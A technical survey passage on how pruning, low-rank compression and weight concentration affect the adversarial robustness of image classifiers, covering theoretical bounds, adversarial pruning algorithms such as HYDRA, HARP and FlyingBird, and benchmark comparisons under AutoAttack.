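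Their results are mixed. They adversarially trained several networks, pruned them by four methods and adversarially trained them again. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks beat their dense original under a 100-step PGD attack, and all four were versions of ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, 14 of 19 did. Many of the differences are below one percentage point.

### When a few neurons or directions dominate

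Barsbey and colleagues look at how evenly a layer spreads its weight. They call a list of numbers θ (q, k, ε)-compressible if keeping its k largest entries and zeroing the rest leaves a relative error of at most ε:

‖θ − θₖ‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε.

Here ε is an approximation error, not an attacker's budget. For the list (10, 2, 1, 1), keeping two entries (k = 2) and measuring by sums (q = 1) discards 2 out of 14, an error of 0.14. The list (6, 6, 1, 1) has the same error, although its two leading entries are equal. The spread β distinguishes such cases by measuring the relative drop from the largest entry to the k-th. It is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

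If the list holds a matrix's absolute row sums, compressibility means that a few neurons dominate and the others are easy to prune. If it holds the singular values, compressibility means that a few directions dominate, so a low-rank matrix (one with few nonzero singular values) can approximate the layer well.

A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The first stretches no input by more than a factor of 1, whereas the second doubles any perturbation that points in its one remaining direction. Barsbey and colleagues separate the two influences, structure and scale, in a bound for a layer with h neurons:

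‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − ε) / (1 − β)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F measures scale, and everything before it depends on structure. With k = 4, the bound for the even matrix is exactly 1. With k = 1, the bound for the concentrated one is 4, twice the true norm. So this is another ceiling, and a high ceiling does not prove high sensitivity. Their appendix supplies the missing half, a lower bound:

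‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²) / k) · ‖W‖_F

This lower bound gives exactly 1 and 2 for the two example matrices. So at a fixed Frobenius norm, strong concentration in a few directions forces a layer's spectral norm up. Guo and colleagues do not give a comparable lower bound.

Whether this amplification carries through a whole network is an open question, because the layers' dominant directions may not align. Barsbey and colleagues added a correction factor for this alignment and found no consistent trend in it as compressibility grew. In a small network trained on a two-class version of MNIST, their bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

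The ℓ∞ version of the bound shows where sparsity can help. Consider three 4 × 4 matrices, all with a Frobenius norm of 2:

| Matrix | Largest absolute row sum |
|---|---|
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 1 |
| Every entry 0.5 | 2 |
| One row of ones, zeros elsewhere | 4 |

The first and third matrices have the same number of zeros. Zeros spread evenly over the rows halve the norm compared with the full matrix. Zeros that empty whole rows double it if the remaining weights grow to keep the total the same. In line with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty favouring individual zero weights could offset the harm from dominant neurons under ℓ∞ attacks, but gave no such benefit against dominant singular directions.

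### Whether attacks use the dominant directions

To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, using a penalty to concentrate the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the leading singular directions and displaced the hidden activations further. In a similar pair of networks on CIFAR-10, attacks used all of the first 20 directions against the unpenalized network but only a few against the penalized one. In one example, PGD converged to a dominant direction within six steps. A black-box attack also found such directions, after about 200 steps.

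Larger networks sometimes lost much of their robustness even where clean accuracy barely changed. For a pretrained Swin Transformer, an attention-based image classifier, fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting reduced clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5% and robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%. A pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.3% to 11.1% under attack, though its clean accuracy also dropped by nine points. For ResNet-18, the pattern held under the full AutoAttack and under Square Attack alone, so misleading gradients are an unlikely explanation.

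An ordinary group lasso pushes whole filters towards zero and also shrinks the weights overall. Under this penalty, the ResNet-18 first became slightly more robust, then much less robust. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the early gain to the smaller weights and the later loss to concentration. Smaller weights might also explain part of the rise in robustness that others measured at moderate sparsity, though nobody has tested this directly.

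The weakness also carries over to new tasks. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100, then frozen except for its last layer, which was replaced and trained for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen part, the less robust the new classifier was. After fine-tuning with the penalty on captioned photographs, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was also easier to fool on ImageNet classes for which it had received no further training. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks were still less robust.

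Dominant directions are the same for every image, so a single "universal" perturbation might fool a network on many images at once. Barsbey and colleagues found that raising a fully connected network's compressibility made it more vulnerable both to universal perturbations and to those tailored to each image, while raising its Frobenius norms made it more vulnerable only to the tailored ones. Conversely, when they trained ResNet-18 networks against universal perturbations, the spread among the leading filters shrank.

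Before pruning, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 network with a sparsity penalty was less robust than one without it, but the penalized network was the better choice at a high pruning ratio. Removing more filters quickly reduced the unpenalized network's accuracy and robustness, while the penalized network kept much more of both.

The results improved further when each layer had its own pruning ratio, set so that all layers had the same approximation error ε. They also improved when training penalized differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, which reduces the spread without making the network harder to prune.

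### Ill-conditioned layers

A matrix's condition number κ, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, limits how much a relative change in the input can grow. If a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.001, no perturbation gets longer, but κ is 1,000. An image of length 1 along the weak direction produces an output of length 0.001. A perturbation of length 0.01 along the strong direction produces an output of length 0.01, ten times the signal. Poor conditioning can therefore reduce robustness by shrinking the signal, even when the Lipschitz constant is small.

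Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, use this to explain why robustness first rises and then falls as weights disappear. On their account, moderate sparsity lowers the Lipschitz constant, but heavy pruning leaves whole rows or columns empty. The smallest singular value is then zero and κ is infinite. Their main theorem is

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W).

This shows that κ must be large if L is large relative to the weights, but it does not establish the explanation, because κ can be large for any L, however small.

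Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning either. They adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without what they call a condition number constraint. The constraint raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.92% to 54.09% at 90% sparsity, and from 45.61% to 53.54% at 95%. But it is a penalty on the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm, which can be lowered by scaling down the whole weight matrix without changing its condition number, κ. The eight-point gain at 95% sparsity is therefore good evidence that controlling the size of the weights helps very sparse networks, but much weaker evidence that reducing κ does.

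Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) control the singular values directly in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*. Low-rank training stores a weight matrix as a product of thin matrices, U S Vᵀ, where S is small and square. They define the condition number as the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, so low rank alone doesn't make it infinite. This ratio still grew dramatically when they trained a small MNIST network by three existing low-rank methods with 80% of the parameters removed. They suggest that the few remaining singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

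Their remedy, CondLR, adjusts S after each update. It finds the root mean square of the singular values and moves any outlier to the edge of a narrow band around it, so that the largest is at most 1 + τ times the smallest. The results below are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255:

| Training method | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
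|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full rank | 0% | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.06% | 32.34% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.54% | 42.37% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.63% | 37.60% |

At both compression levels, making the singular values more equal recovered much or all of the robustness that plain low-rank training lost. Perfect conditioning (τ = 0) was worse than slightly imperfect conditioning at 50% compression but better at 80%, so the condition number κ cannot be the only factor affecting robustness. An attack stronger than FGSM could change the ranking of methods that differ by only a few points.

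### The number of parameters

A different argument ignores the structure of the weights and counts them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd / p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit.

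The proof relies on the fact that, for high-dimensional data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. The probability that one fixed function fits n such labels on d-dimensional inputs is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p), as the law states.

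A version of the bound for sparse networks replaces p with the number of nonzero weights, times a logarithmic factor. Pruning raises the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of about √10 (3.2) at 90% sparsity and 10 at 99%. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the bound, because the gain is at most logarithmic in the size of the large network.

The law rests on several assumptions:

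- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the concentration property on which the proof relies, or are a mixture of groups that do.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The network's training error is below the noise level, so it has memorized some of the noise.
- The weights are not astronomically large.

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody knows how well it describes photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard probability bound only when the Lipschitz constant is moderate, below roughly √d. The third assumption matters most for pruning, because the law doesn't apply to a network pruned so heavily that it no longer fits the noise.

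In a passage they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data and guessed that robust ImageNet classifiers might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had 10⁸ to 10⁹. If so, networks are already smaller than robustness requires, and pruning shrinks them further. But the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a dense network whose constant is far above that bound could lose many weights without becoming steeper. The constant is also the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope. A high lower bound therefore does not mean that typical images are easy to attack.

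*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, up to a logarithmic factor, without limiting the size of the weights. For three-layer networks, the law does require such a limit. Shmalo's minimum depends on the number of distinct bends in the network's function, and each hidden neuron contributes at most one. Deleting individual connections or storing the first layer in low-rank form therefore leaves the minimum unchanged as long as the bends remain distinct, while removing three quarters of the neurons roughly doubles it.

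## Algorithms that prune with an adversarial objective

Magnitude pruning takes no account of attacks. A large weight may be one that an attacker can exploit, while a small one may carry a signal too strong for the attacker to erase. Since about 2019, researchers have therefore brought the attack into the choice of which weights to delete. Most of their methods aim at the same problem:

minimize, over masks m with at most k ones, the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

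The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from adversarial training. The trainer's problem is harder than before because each mask entry is either 0 or 1, so gradient descent cannot move it gradually between the two. Trying masks one by one is infeasible, and each mask needs its own attack, since adversarial examples made for one pruned network may not fool another. Evaluating a single mask with ten-step PGD on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes half a million gradient computations.

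Sparsity also reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained small VGG-style networks from scratch at several levels of sparsity. At 75% sparsity, ordinary training kept 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy, while adversarial training kept only 74% of its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 79% at 2/255. Larger networks lost less, but their robustness still fell faster than their clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a possible reason. Adversarial training leaves fewer weights near zero than ordinary training does, so fewer can be removed without much harm.

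### Six weights and two masks

A classifier with six weights illustrates how ranking weights by magnitude can differ from ranking them by importance to robustness. Its score is the weighted sum of six inputs, and its answer is correct if the score is positive. The inputs are centred on zero, so they can be negative. An attacker can shift each input by up to 0.2 and does the most harm by lowering them all by 0.2, because every weight is positive. A weight w on an input x therefore adds w · x to the clean score and w · (x − 0.2) to the score under attack.

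| Weight | Input | Adds to clean score | Adds under attack | Kept by magnitude | Kept by robust importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.120 | −0.080 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.080 | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | −0.030 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.040 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.010 | no | no |

With all six weights, the clean score is 0.635 and the score under attack is 0.035, so the dense classifier is still correct under attack, but only just. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity keeps the weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The clean score is then 0.45, but the attack succeeds by lowering it to −0.03. Keeping 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 instead gives a lower clean score, 0.395, but a higher score under attack, 0.135. The largest weight reduces robustness here because its input is only 0.12, and the attacker can change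 it by more than that.

In a real network, the value of one weight depends on which others remain, so nobody can rank the weights separately like this. Pruning methods have to find a good combination, and they differ in when they look for it. Piras and colleagues sorted 26 methods by that criterion:

| When pruning happens | Usual steps | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Adversarially train the dense network, choose a mask, finetune the remaining weights | 15 |
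| Before training | Search for a mask, reset the weights, adversarially train the sparse network | 6 |
| During training | Delete and restore weights in the course of a single adversarial training run | 5 |

The search in the second row usually involves some training too, but Piras and colleagues treat it as an architecture search and count only the later training of the sparse network as training.

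### Learning an importance score for each weight

HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, prunes after training. Several later methods build on it. It has five steps:

1. Adversarially train the dense network.
2. Give every weight an importance score that starts out proportional to the weight.
3. Freeze the weights and adjust the scores by gradient descent on the robust loss.
4. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value.
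5. Adversarially train the remaining weights, starting from their values before pruning.

For a weight θᵢ in a given layer, the starting score is

sᵢ = √(6 / fan-in) · θᵢ / max|θ|,

where the maximum is over the layer's weights and fan-in is the number of inputs that each filter sums over. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels has a fan-in of 576, so the square root is about 0.102. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 starts with a score of 0.041. The first mask is therefore the same as the one from magnitude pruning, and training then improves on it.

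In step 3, the forward pass uses only the weights with the top scores. PGD generates adversarial examples against this pruned network. As in quantization-aware training, the backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which treats each mask entry as if it changed by the same amount as its score. The scores of pruned weights also change, so a weight can return to the mask if restoring it would lower the robust loss. On CIFAR-10, this step takes 20 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 100 each for pretraining and finetuning.

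Robust accuracy depends heavily on how the scores are initialized. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, the scaled initialization gave 41.7% robust accuracy under PGD after finetuning, compared with 36.4% to 36.8% for four common random initializations and 34.1% for plain magnitude pruning. At 90% sparsity, the scaled initialization reached 49.5%, but the random ones reached only about 45%, below the 47.7% from magnitude pruning. Sehwag and colleagues found that with the scaled initialization, gradients stayed much larger throughout the search and the search converged faster.

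The finished masks resemble the six-weight example. They remove most of the very small weights, but they also remove some large ones while keeping smaller ones.

Pruning alone can make a network more robust. Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG-16 that was trained only on ordinary images and had 0% robust accuracy. They used the robust loss to choose half of its weights to delete, and did not finetune the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a dense VGG-16 after adversarial training. The same search works with the losses used in certified training.

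*Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) also prunes after training, but estimates each weight's importance to robustness from second derivatives of the loss instead of learning a score.

### A different sparsity for each layer

HYDRA removes the same fraction of weights from every layer to avoid pruning the large fully connected layers too heavily. At extreme sparsity, this leaves too few weights in the small layers. The first layer of a VGG-16 has 1,728 weights, so at 99.9% sparsity only about two remain to process the input image.

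Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, present HARP, which learns how much to keep in each layer along with HYDRA-style scores. Each layer has a trainable number r that sets the fraction a of its weights to keep:

a = a_min + (1 − a_min) · sigmoid(r).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The floor a_min is a tenth of the fraction of weights that the whole network should keep, so no layer can lose all its weights. If the network should keep 1% of its weights, every layer keeps at least 0.1%.

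A penalty pushes the network as a whole towards its target size:

γ · max( weights kept / weights allowed − 1, 0 ).

The penalty is 2γ for a network with three times the allowed weights and zero for one at or below the target. Zhao and Wressnegger start with a small γ, so the first epochs mostly improve robustness. They raise γ in steps until the network reaches its target, then keep it fixed while training continues to improve the mask. In their example with a target of 99% sparsity, every layer starts with 10% of its weights.

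To separate the two parts of the method, they trained versions that learned only the scores or only the sparsity per layer. These are the clean and PGD accuracies of an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10:

| What training adjusts | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, equal sparsity in all layers | 65.1% / 39.8% | 50.3% / 34.0% |
| Sparsity per layer only, scores from magnitude | 76.2% / 46.7% | 36.8% / 28.0% |
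| Both | 78.5% / 48.7% | 59.1% / 37.4% |

At 99% sparsity, how sparsity was divided among layers mattered more than which weights were chosen within each layer. The reverse was true at 99.9%, but those results are harder to trust. The version with learned scores and equal sparsity across layers is nearly the same as HYDRA, yet HYDRA scored only 23.4% and 20.6% at 99.9% in the main comparison, so some other detail of the training must account for the difference.

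Zhao and Wressnegger also tested a simpler fix, giving HYDRA the layer sparsities from LAMP, a rule that derives them from the sizes of the trained weights. At 99.9% sparsity, they raised HYDRA's scores to 57.9% and 36.0%, only slightly below HARP's, but on ImageNet they made HYDRA worse. HARP tends to keep more weights in the first and last layers, whereas LAMP keeps more in the middle ones.

### Making the mask less sensitive to small changes

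Because a score either makes the top k or does not, a tiny change in the scores can replace many weights in the mask at once. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, propose an addition to HYDRA, HARP and similar methods that looks for scores where such changes do little harm:

minimize over s [ the maximum, over small shifts z, of the robust loss with the mask from s + z ].

Each update first shifts the scores by one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at the shifted scores to improve the original ones. The shift is at most 0.1% to 0.75% of the norm of each layer's scores, depending on the network and dataset. These updates begin after five ordinary warm-up epochs. From then on, the mask of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 generally stayed closer to the first mask of the search than it did without the shifts.

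On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. With HARP on a ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.1%. The gains with HYDRA on the same architecture were often no larger than the spread between runs. S2AP also shifts the weights in a similar way during finetuning, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from steadier masks.

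Piras, Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to a small, eight-layer vision transformer that splits a CIFAR-sized image into 64 patches. They pruned it to 20%, 40% and 60% sparsity, much less than the 80% to 99% they used for their convolutional networks.

### Alternating between training and pruning

Ye and colleagues let the weights change while the mask takes shape. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique that splits a constrained problem into easier ones. It works with two versions of the weights: θ, which can take any values, and z, which may have only k nonzero entries. A third list, u, starts at zero and accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

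1. Adversarially train θ with an added penalty, (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖², that pulls it towards z − u.
2. Set z to θ + u, then zero all but its k largest entries.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose θ is (0.9, 0.4) and k is 1. The first round sets z to (0.9, 0) and u to (0, 0.4). The penalty now pulls the second weight past zero, towards −0.4, so the pull is stronger. If removing that weight would raise the robust loss a lot, adversarial training may hold it at 0.3. Its entry in θ + u is then 0.7 after one such round and 1.0 after two. This exceeds 0.9, so the second weight replaces the first in z.

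The robust loss can therefore influence the mask, but only through the sizes of the weights. Sehwag and colleagues object that ADMM still relies on the assumption behind magnitude pruning, that small weights matter least. ADMM adapts easily to structured pruning. To remove filters, step 2 ranks them by the sum of their squared weights. In tests by Ye and colleagues, removing single weights preserved the most accuracy and robustness, and removing filters preserved the least.

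Structured pruning can greatly reduce robustness. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of a VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA.

### Why not train a small network?

Ye and colleagues compared training a small robust network directly, which is simpler, with training a larger one and using ADMM to remove filters. On MNIST, the narrowest network they tested reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it predicted the same class for every image and scored 11.35%, with or without an attack. A network four times as wide, pruned to the same size, reached 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% under PGD.

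The pruned network is robust at this small size, so the failure came from the training. Ye and colleagues tried seven initialization methods, with several optimizers and ten random seeds each, and nearly every run got stuck at 11.35% accuracy. They suggest that extra parameters help adversarial training find a good solution, even if the solution needs far fewer.

Their CIFAR-10 results are much less dramatic. In this table, width 16 is a full ResNet-18, and each pair gives clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD:

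| Final width | Adversarially trained at that width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| 2 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

Pruning did better at every width, though by only 0.4 to 3.6 points in robust accuracy. The starting network did not need to be very large, since a width-1 network pruned from width 2 scored 64.53% and 37.90%, about the same as one pruned from width 16. Pruning has a clearer advantage when it removes individual weights. Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch at 99% sparsity and got 24.6% robust accuracy, 17.1 points less than with HYDRA.

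### Robust lottery tickets

Lottery-ticket pruning is another way to train a small network. It finds a good mask, then resets the weights and trains only those the mask keeps. A robust winning ticket is a mask and a set of initial weights that adversarial training can turn into a network as robust as the dense one. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022), which requires better robustness than the full model.

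Ye and colleagues doubted that such tickets exist. They gave small MNIST networks initial weights inherited from larger ones, and many still got stuck at 11.35% accuracy. But the results were mixed, since a width-2 network failed when it inherited weights from width 4 or 16 but reached 90.19% accuracy under attack when it inherited them from width 8.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, replied that the networks were too small. They reproduced the failure with a small network at 80% sparsity, then found winning tickets on the same dataset with VGG-16. Wang, Liao and colleagues also found winning tickets under adversarial training, and concluded that these tickets need more capacity than ordinary winning tickets.

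The procedure of Li, Wang and colleagues runs the cycle once. They save the random initial weights, adversarially train the dense network with FGSM, and delete the smallest 80% of the weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their saved values and adversarially train the sparse network with PGD. Single-step training takes little compute but produces a network with little real robustness. Their FGSM-trained dense network had 89% accuracy under FGSM but 0.4% under 20-step PGD. The pruning mask from this network still worked about as well as one from a network trained with PGD.

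The sparse network therefore probably does not inherit its robustness from the dense one. The mask seems to preserve connections that are useful for training in general. The practical gain is speed. For a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10, finding the mask and training the ticket for 40 epochs took 69,552 seconds, compared with 134,764 for adversarial training of the dense network. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was about the same, at 50.37% for the ticket and 50.07% for the dense network. Training the ticket for 100 epochs made the whole procedure slower than dense training and brought no further gain.

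The search can take even less computation. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train the dense network on ordinary images and compute a magnitude mask after each epoch. Once several successive masks are nearly identical, they stop ordinary training and begin adversarial training with the latest mask. On CIFAR-100 at 90% and 95% sparsity, masks from ordinary training led to robust accuracy up to 1.27 points higher than masks from adversarial training.

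Some methods choose the mask before any training. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) does this at initialization, using a mathematical description of how adversarial training would proceed. The calculation requires a lot of computation, and the paper has no ImageNet experiments. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) never trains the weights, even after pruning. Like HYDRA, it learns importance scores on the robust loss, but it does so in a network with random weights, so all of the robustness comes from the mask. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes a version in which every weight is fixed at +1 or −1.

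### Pruning in the course of adversarial training

Methods that prune during training need only one training run. *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TwinRep, which replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers, a · b. The gradient for a is the weight's gradient multiplied by b, and the gradient for b is the weight's gradient multiplied by a. If a weight of 0.01 has both factors at 0.1, each factor's gradient is only a tenth of the weight's gradient, so small weights tend to stay small.

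Training can also penalize the squares of both factors of each weight w = ab. The smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |w|, so this acts as a penalty on the weight's absolute value. Such a penalty pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight gets, so training produces many weights that can be removed with little harm. After pruning, multiplying the factors gives an ordinary network with no extra parameters.

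FlyingBird, by Chen and colleagues, starts from a random mask and keeps the sparsity constant during adversarial training. Every 2,000 training steps, it deletes the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes and restores an equal number of deleted ones. It restores those with the largest gradients, since changing them would lower the robust loss fastest. Deleted weights are all zero, so they can't be ranked by magnitude. The restored weights start at zero. Each update replaces half of the weights at first, and this share shrinks as training goes on.

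A variant, FlyingBird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It deletes more weights if the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data has widened in most of the recent epochs, and restores more weights if the loss on held-out images has stopped changing.

Chen and colleagues designed these methods partly to counter robust overfitting. In long adversarial training runs, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, even as it continues to rise on training images. A network with fewer weights has less room to memorize the adversarial examples it trains on. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, both at the best epoch (chosen on held-out images) and at the end:

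| Network | Best epoch | Final epoch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 |
| Smaller dense network, as many weights as at 90% sparsity | 46.81% | 45.48% | 1.33 |
| Random fixed mask, 90% sparsity | 47.09% | 44.97% | 2.12 |
| FlyingBird, 90% sparsity | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 |
| FlyingBird+, 90% sparsity | 50.88% | 49.27% | 1.61 |

The smaller dense network had the smallest drop, so having fewer weights is enough to reduce overfitting. Moving the connections around matters because it preserves the peak, which the smaller network and the random mask lowered by about four points.

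FlyingBird's gain over the dense network depends on when training stops. At the final epoch, FlyingBird+ leads by 5.66 points. But at its best epoch, the dense network reaches 51.10%, slightly more than either sparse network reaches at 90% sparsity. At 80% sparsity, where FlyingBird+ peaks at 51.70%, its lead is only 0.60 points.

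## How adversarially pruned networks score under one strong attack

Developers tested these methods with different networks, sparsities and attacks, so their reported robustness scores are hard to compare. Piras and colleagues retested the methods under the same conditions. They could run the code for 11 of the 26 methods they surveyed. Two other implementations either had bugs they could not fix or did not extend to the networks in the test.

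They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. Ten methods removed single weights, at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, and four removed filters, at 50%, 75% and 90%. Every network that trained successfully then faced AutoAttack on the whole test set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are robust accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the removal of single weights:

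| Method | Dense network | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | none (prunes during training) | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| Magnitude pruning | not reported | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | not reported | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, and they did so with both architectures.

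### Why HARP drops once and then levels off

HARP loses four points of robust accuracy by 90% sparsity and almost nothing more between 90% and 99%. A change in the training loss may explain the initial drop better than pruning does. The dense network's scores match those of a network that Zhao and Wressnegger trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With standard adversarial training, their dense ResNet-18 scored only 45.30% under AutoAttack but had higher clean accuracy, 82.89% compared with 81.30%. The pruned HARP networks in the benchmark score closer to this second network, with about 83% clean accuracy and 45.5% robust accuracy.

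In their later work on S2AP, Piras, Zhao and colleagues used TRADES for pretraining, pruning and finetuning. HARP without their addition then gave these AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Dense | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.36% | 48.86% | 49.47% | 48.29% | 42.24% |
| VGG-16 | 45.09% | 45.20% | 45.53% | 44.74% | 41.38% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 50.12% | 50.08% | 50.52% | 50.57% | 44.68% |

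Removing 90% of the weights does not measurably lower the three networks' scores under the attack, and removing 95% lowers them by about a point at most. Most of the loss comes between 95% and 99%, where the scores fall another 3.4 to 6.1 points.

The 99% figure is somewhat uncertain even in this comparison. Zhao and Wressnegger also used TRADES but reported 45.53% for HARP on ResNet-18 at that sparsity, more than three points above the later benchmark result. In the benchmark, HARP leads FlyingBird by about as much at 99% sparsity, so retraining could change the order of methods this close.

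### Sparsity per layer

Piras and colleagues attribute the lead of HARP and FlyingBird to both methods finding a suitable sparsity for each layer. The benchmark alone is weak evidence for this, because the ten methods differ in many other ways. HARP also started from a better dense network than HYDRA, leading by 2.56 points before pruning and by 2.06 points at 90% sparsity.

The S2AP experiments remove this head start by pruning the same dense network with both methods. On ResNet-18, HARP beat HYDRA by 2.7 points at 90% sparsity, 5.3 at 95% and 6.1 at 99%. On WideResNet-28-4, it led by only 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 points at the same sparsities, so the size of HARP's lead depends on the architecture.

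Letting the pruning rate vary by layer does not ensure a high score. Masking Adversarial Damage (MAD) also ranks weights across the whole network, yet its ResNet-18 scored 29.26% at 99% sparsity, well below HYDRA, which prunes every layer equally.

At 90% sparsity, the four methods that remove filters generally scored lower than their unstructured versions. HARP, for example, scored 41.59% on ResNet-18 instead of 45.40%. TwinRep was the exception, scoring 44.30% with filters removed and 42.93% with single weights removed, even though unstructured pruning allows far more masks. Its unstructured score must therefore partly reflect how well the training went, not just the limits of a sparse network.

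### A cheap baseline

Few of the papers that propose elaborate pruning criteria compare them with magnitude pruning. Piras and colleagues made this comparison and then gave magnitude pruning different sparsities per layer, using LAMP, short for layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning. LAMP needs no training of its own. It gives each weight w the score

w² / (sum of v² over all weights v in the same layer with |v| ≥ |w|)

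and deletes the weights with the lowest scores in the whole network.

Suppose one layer has the weights 0.90, 0.12 and 0.10, and the next has 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. Deleting the three smallest weights overall would empty the second layer and disconnect the network. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.017 and 0.012 in the first layer and 1, 0.44 and 0.25 in the second. LAMP deletes the weights with the lowest scores, which are 0.12 and 0.10 in the first layer and 0.07 in the second. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP never empties a layer while lower-scoring weights remain elsewhere.

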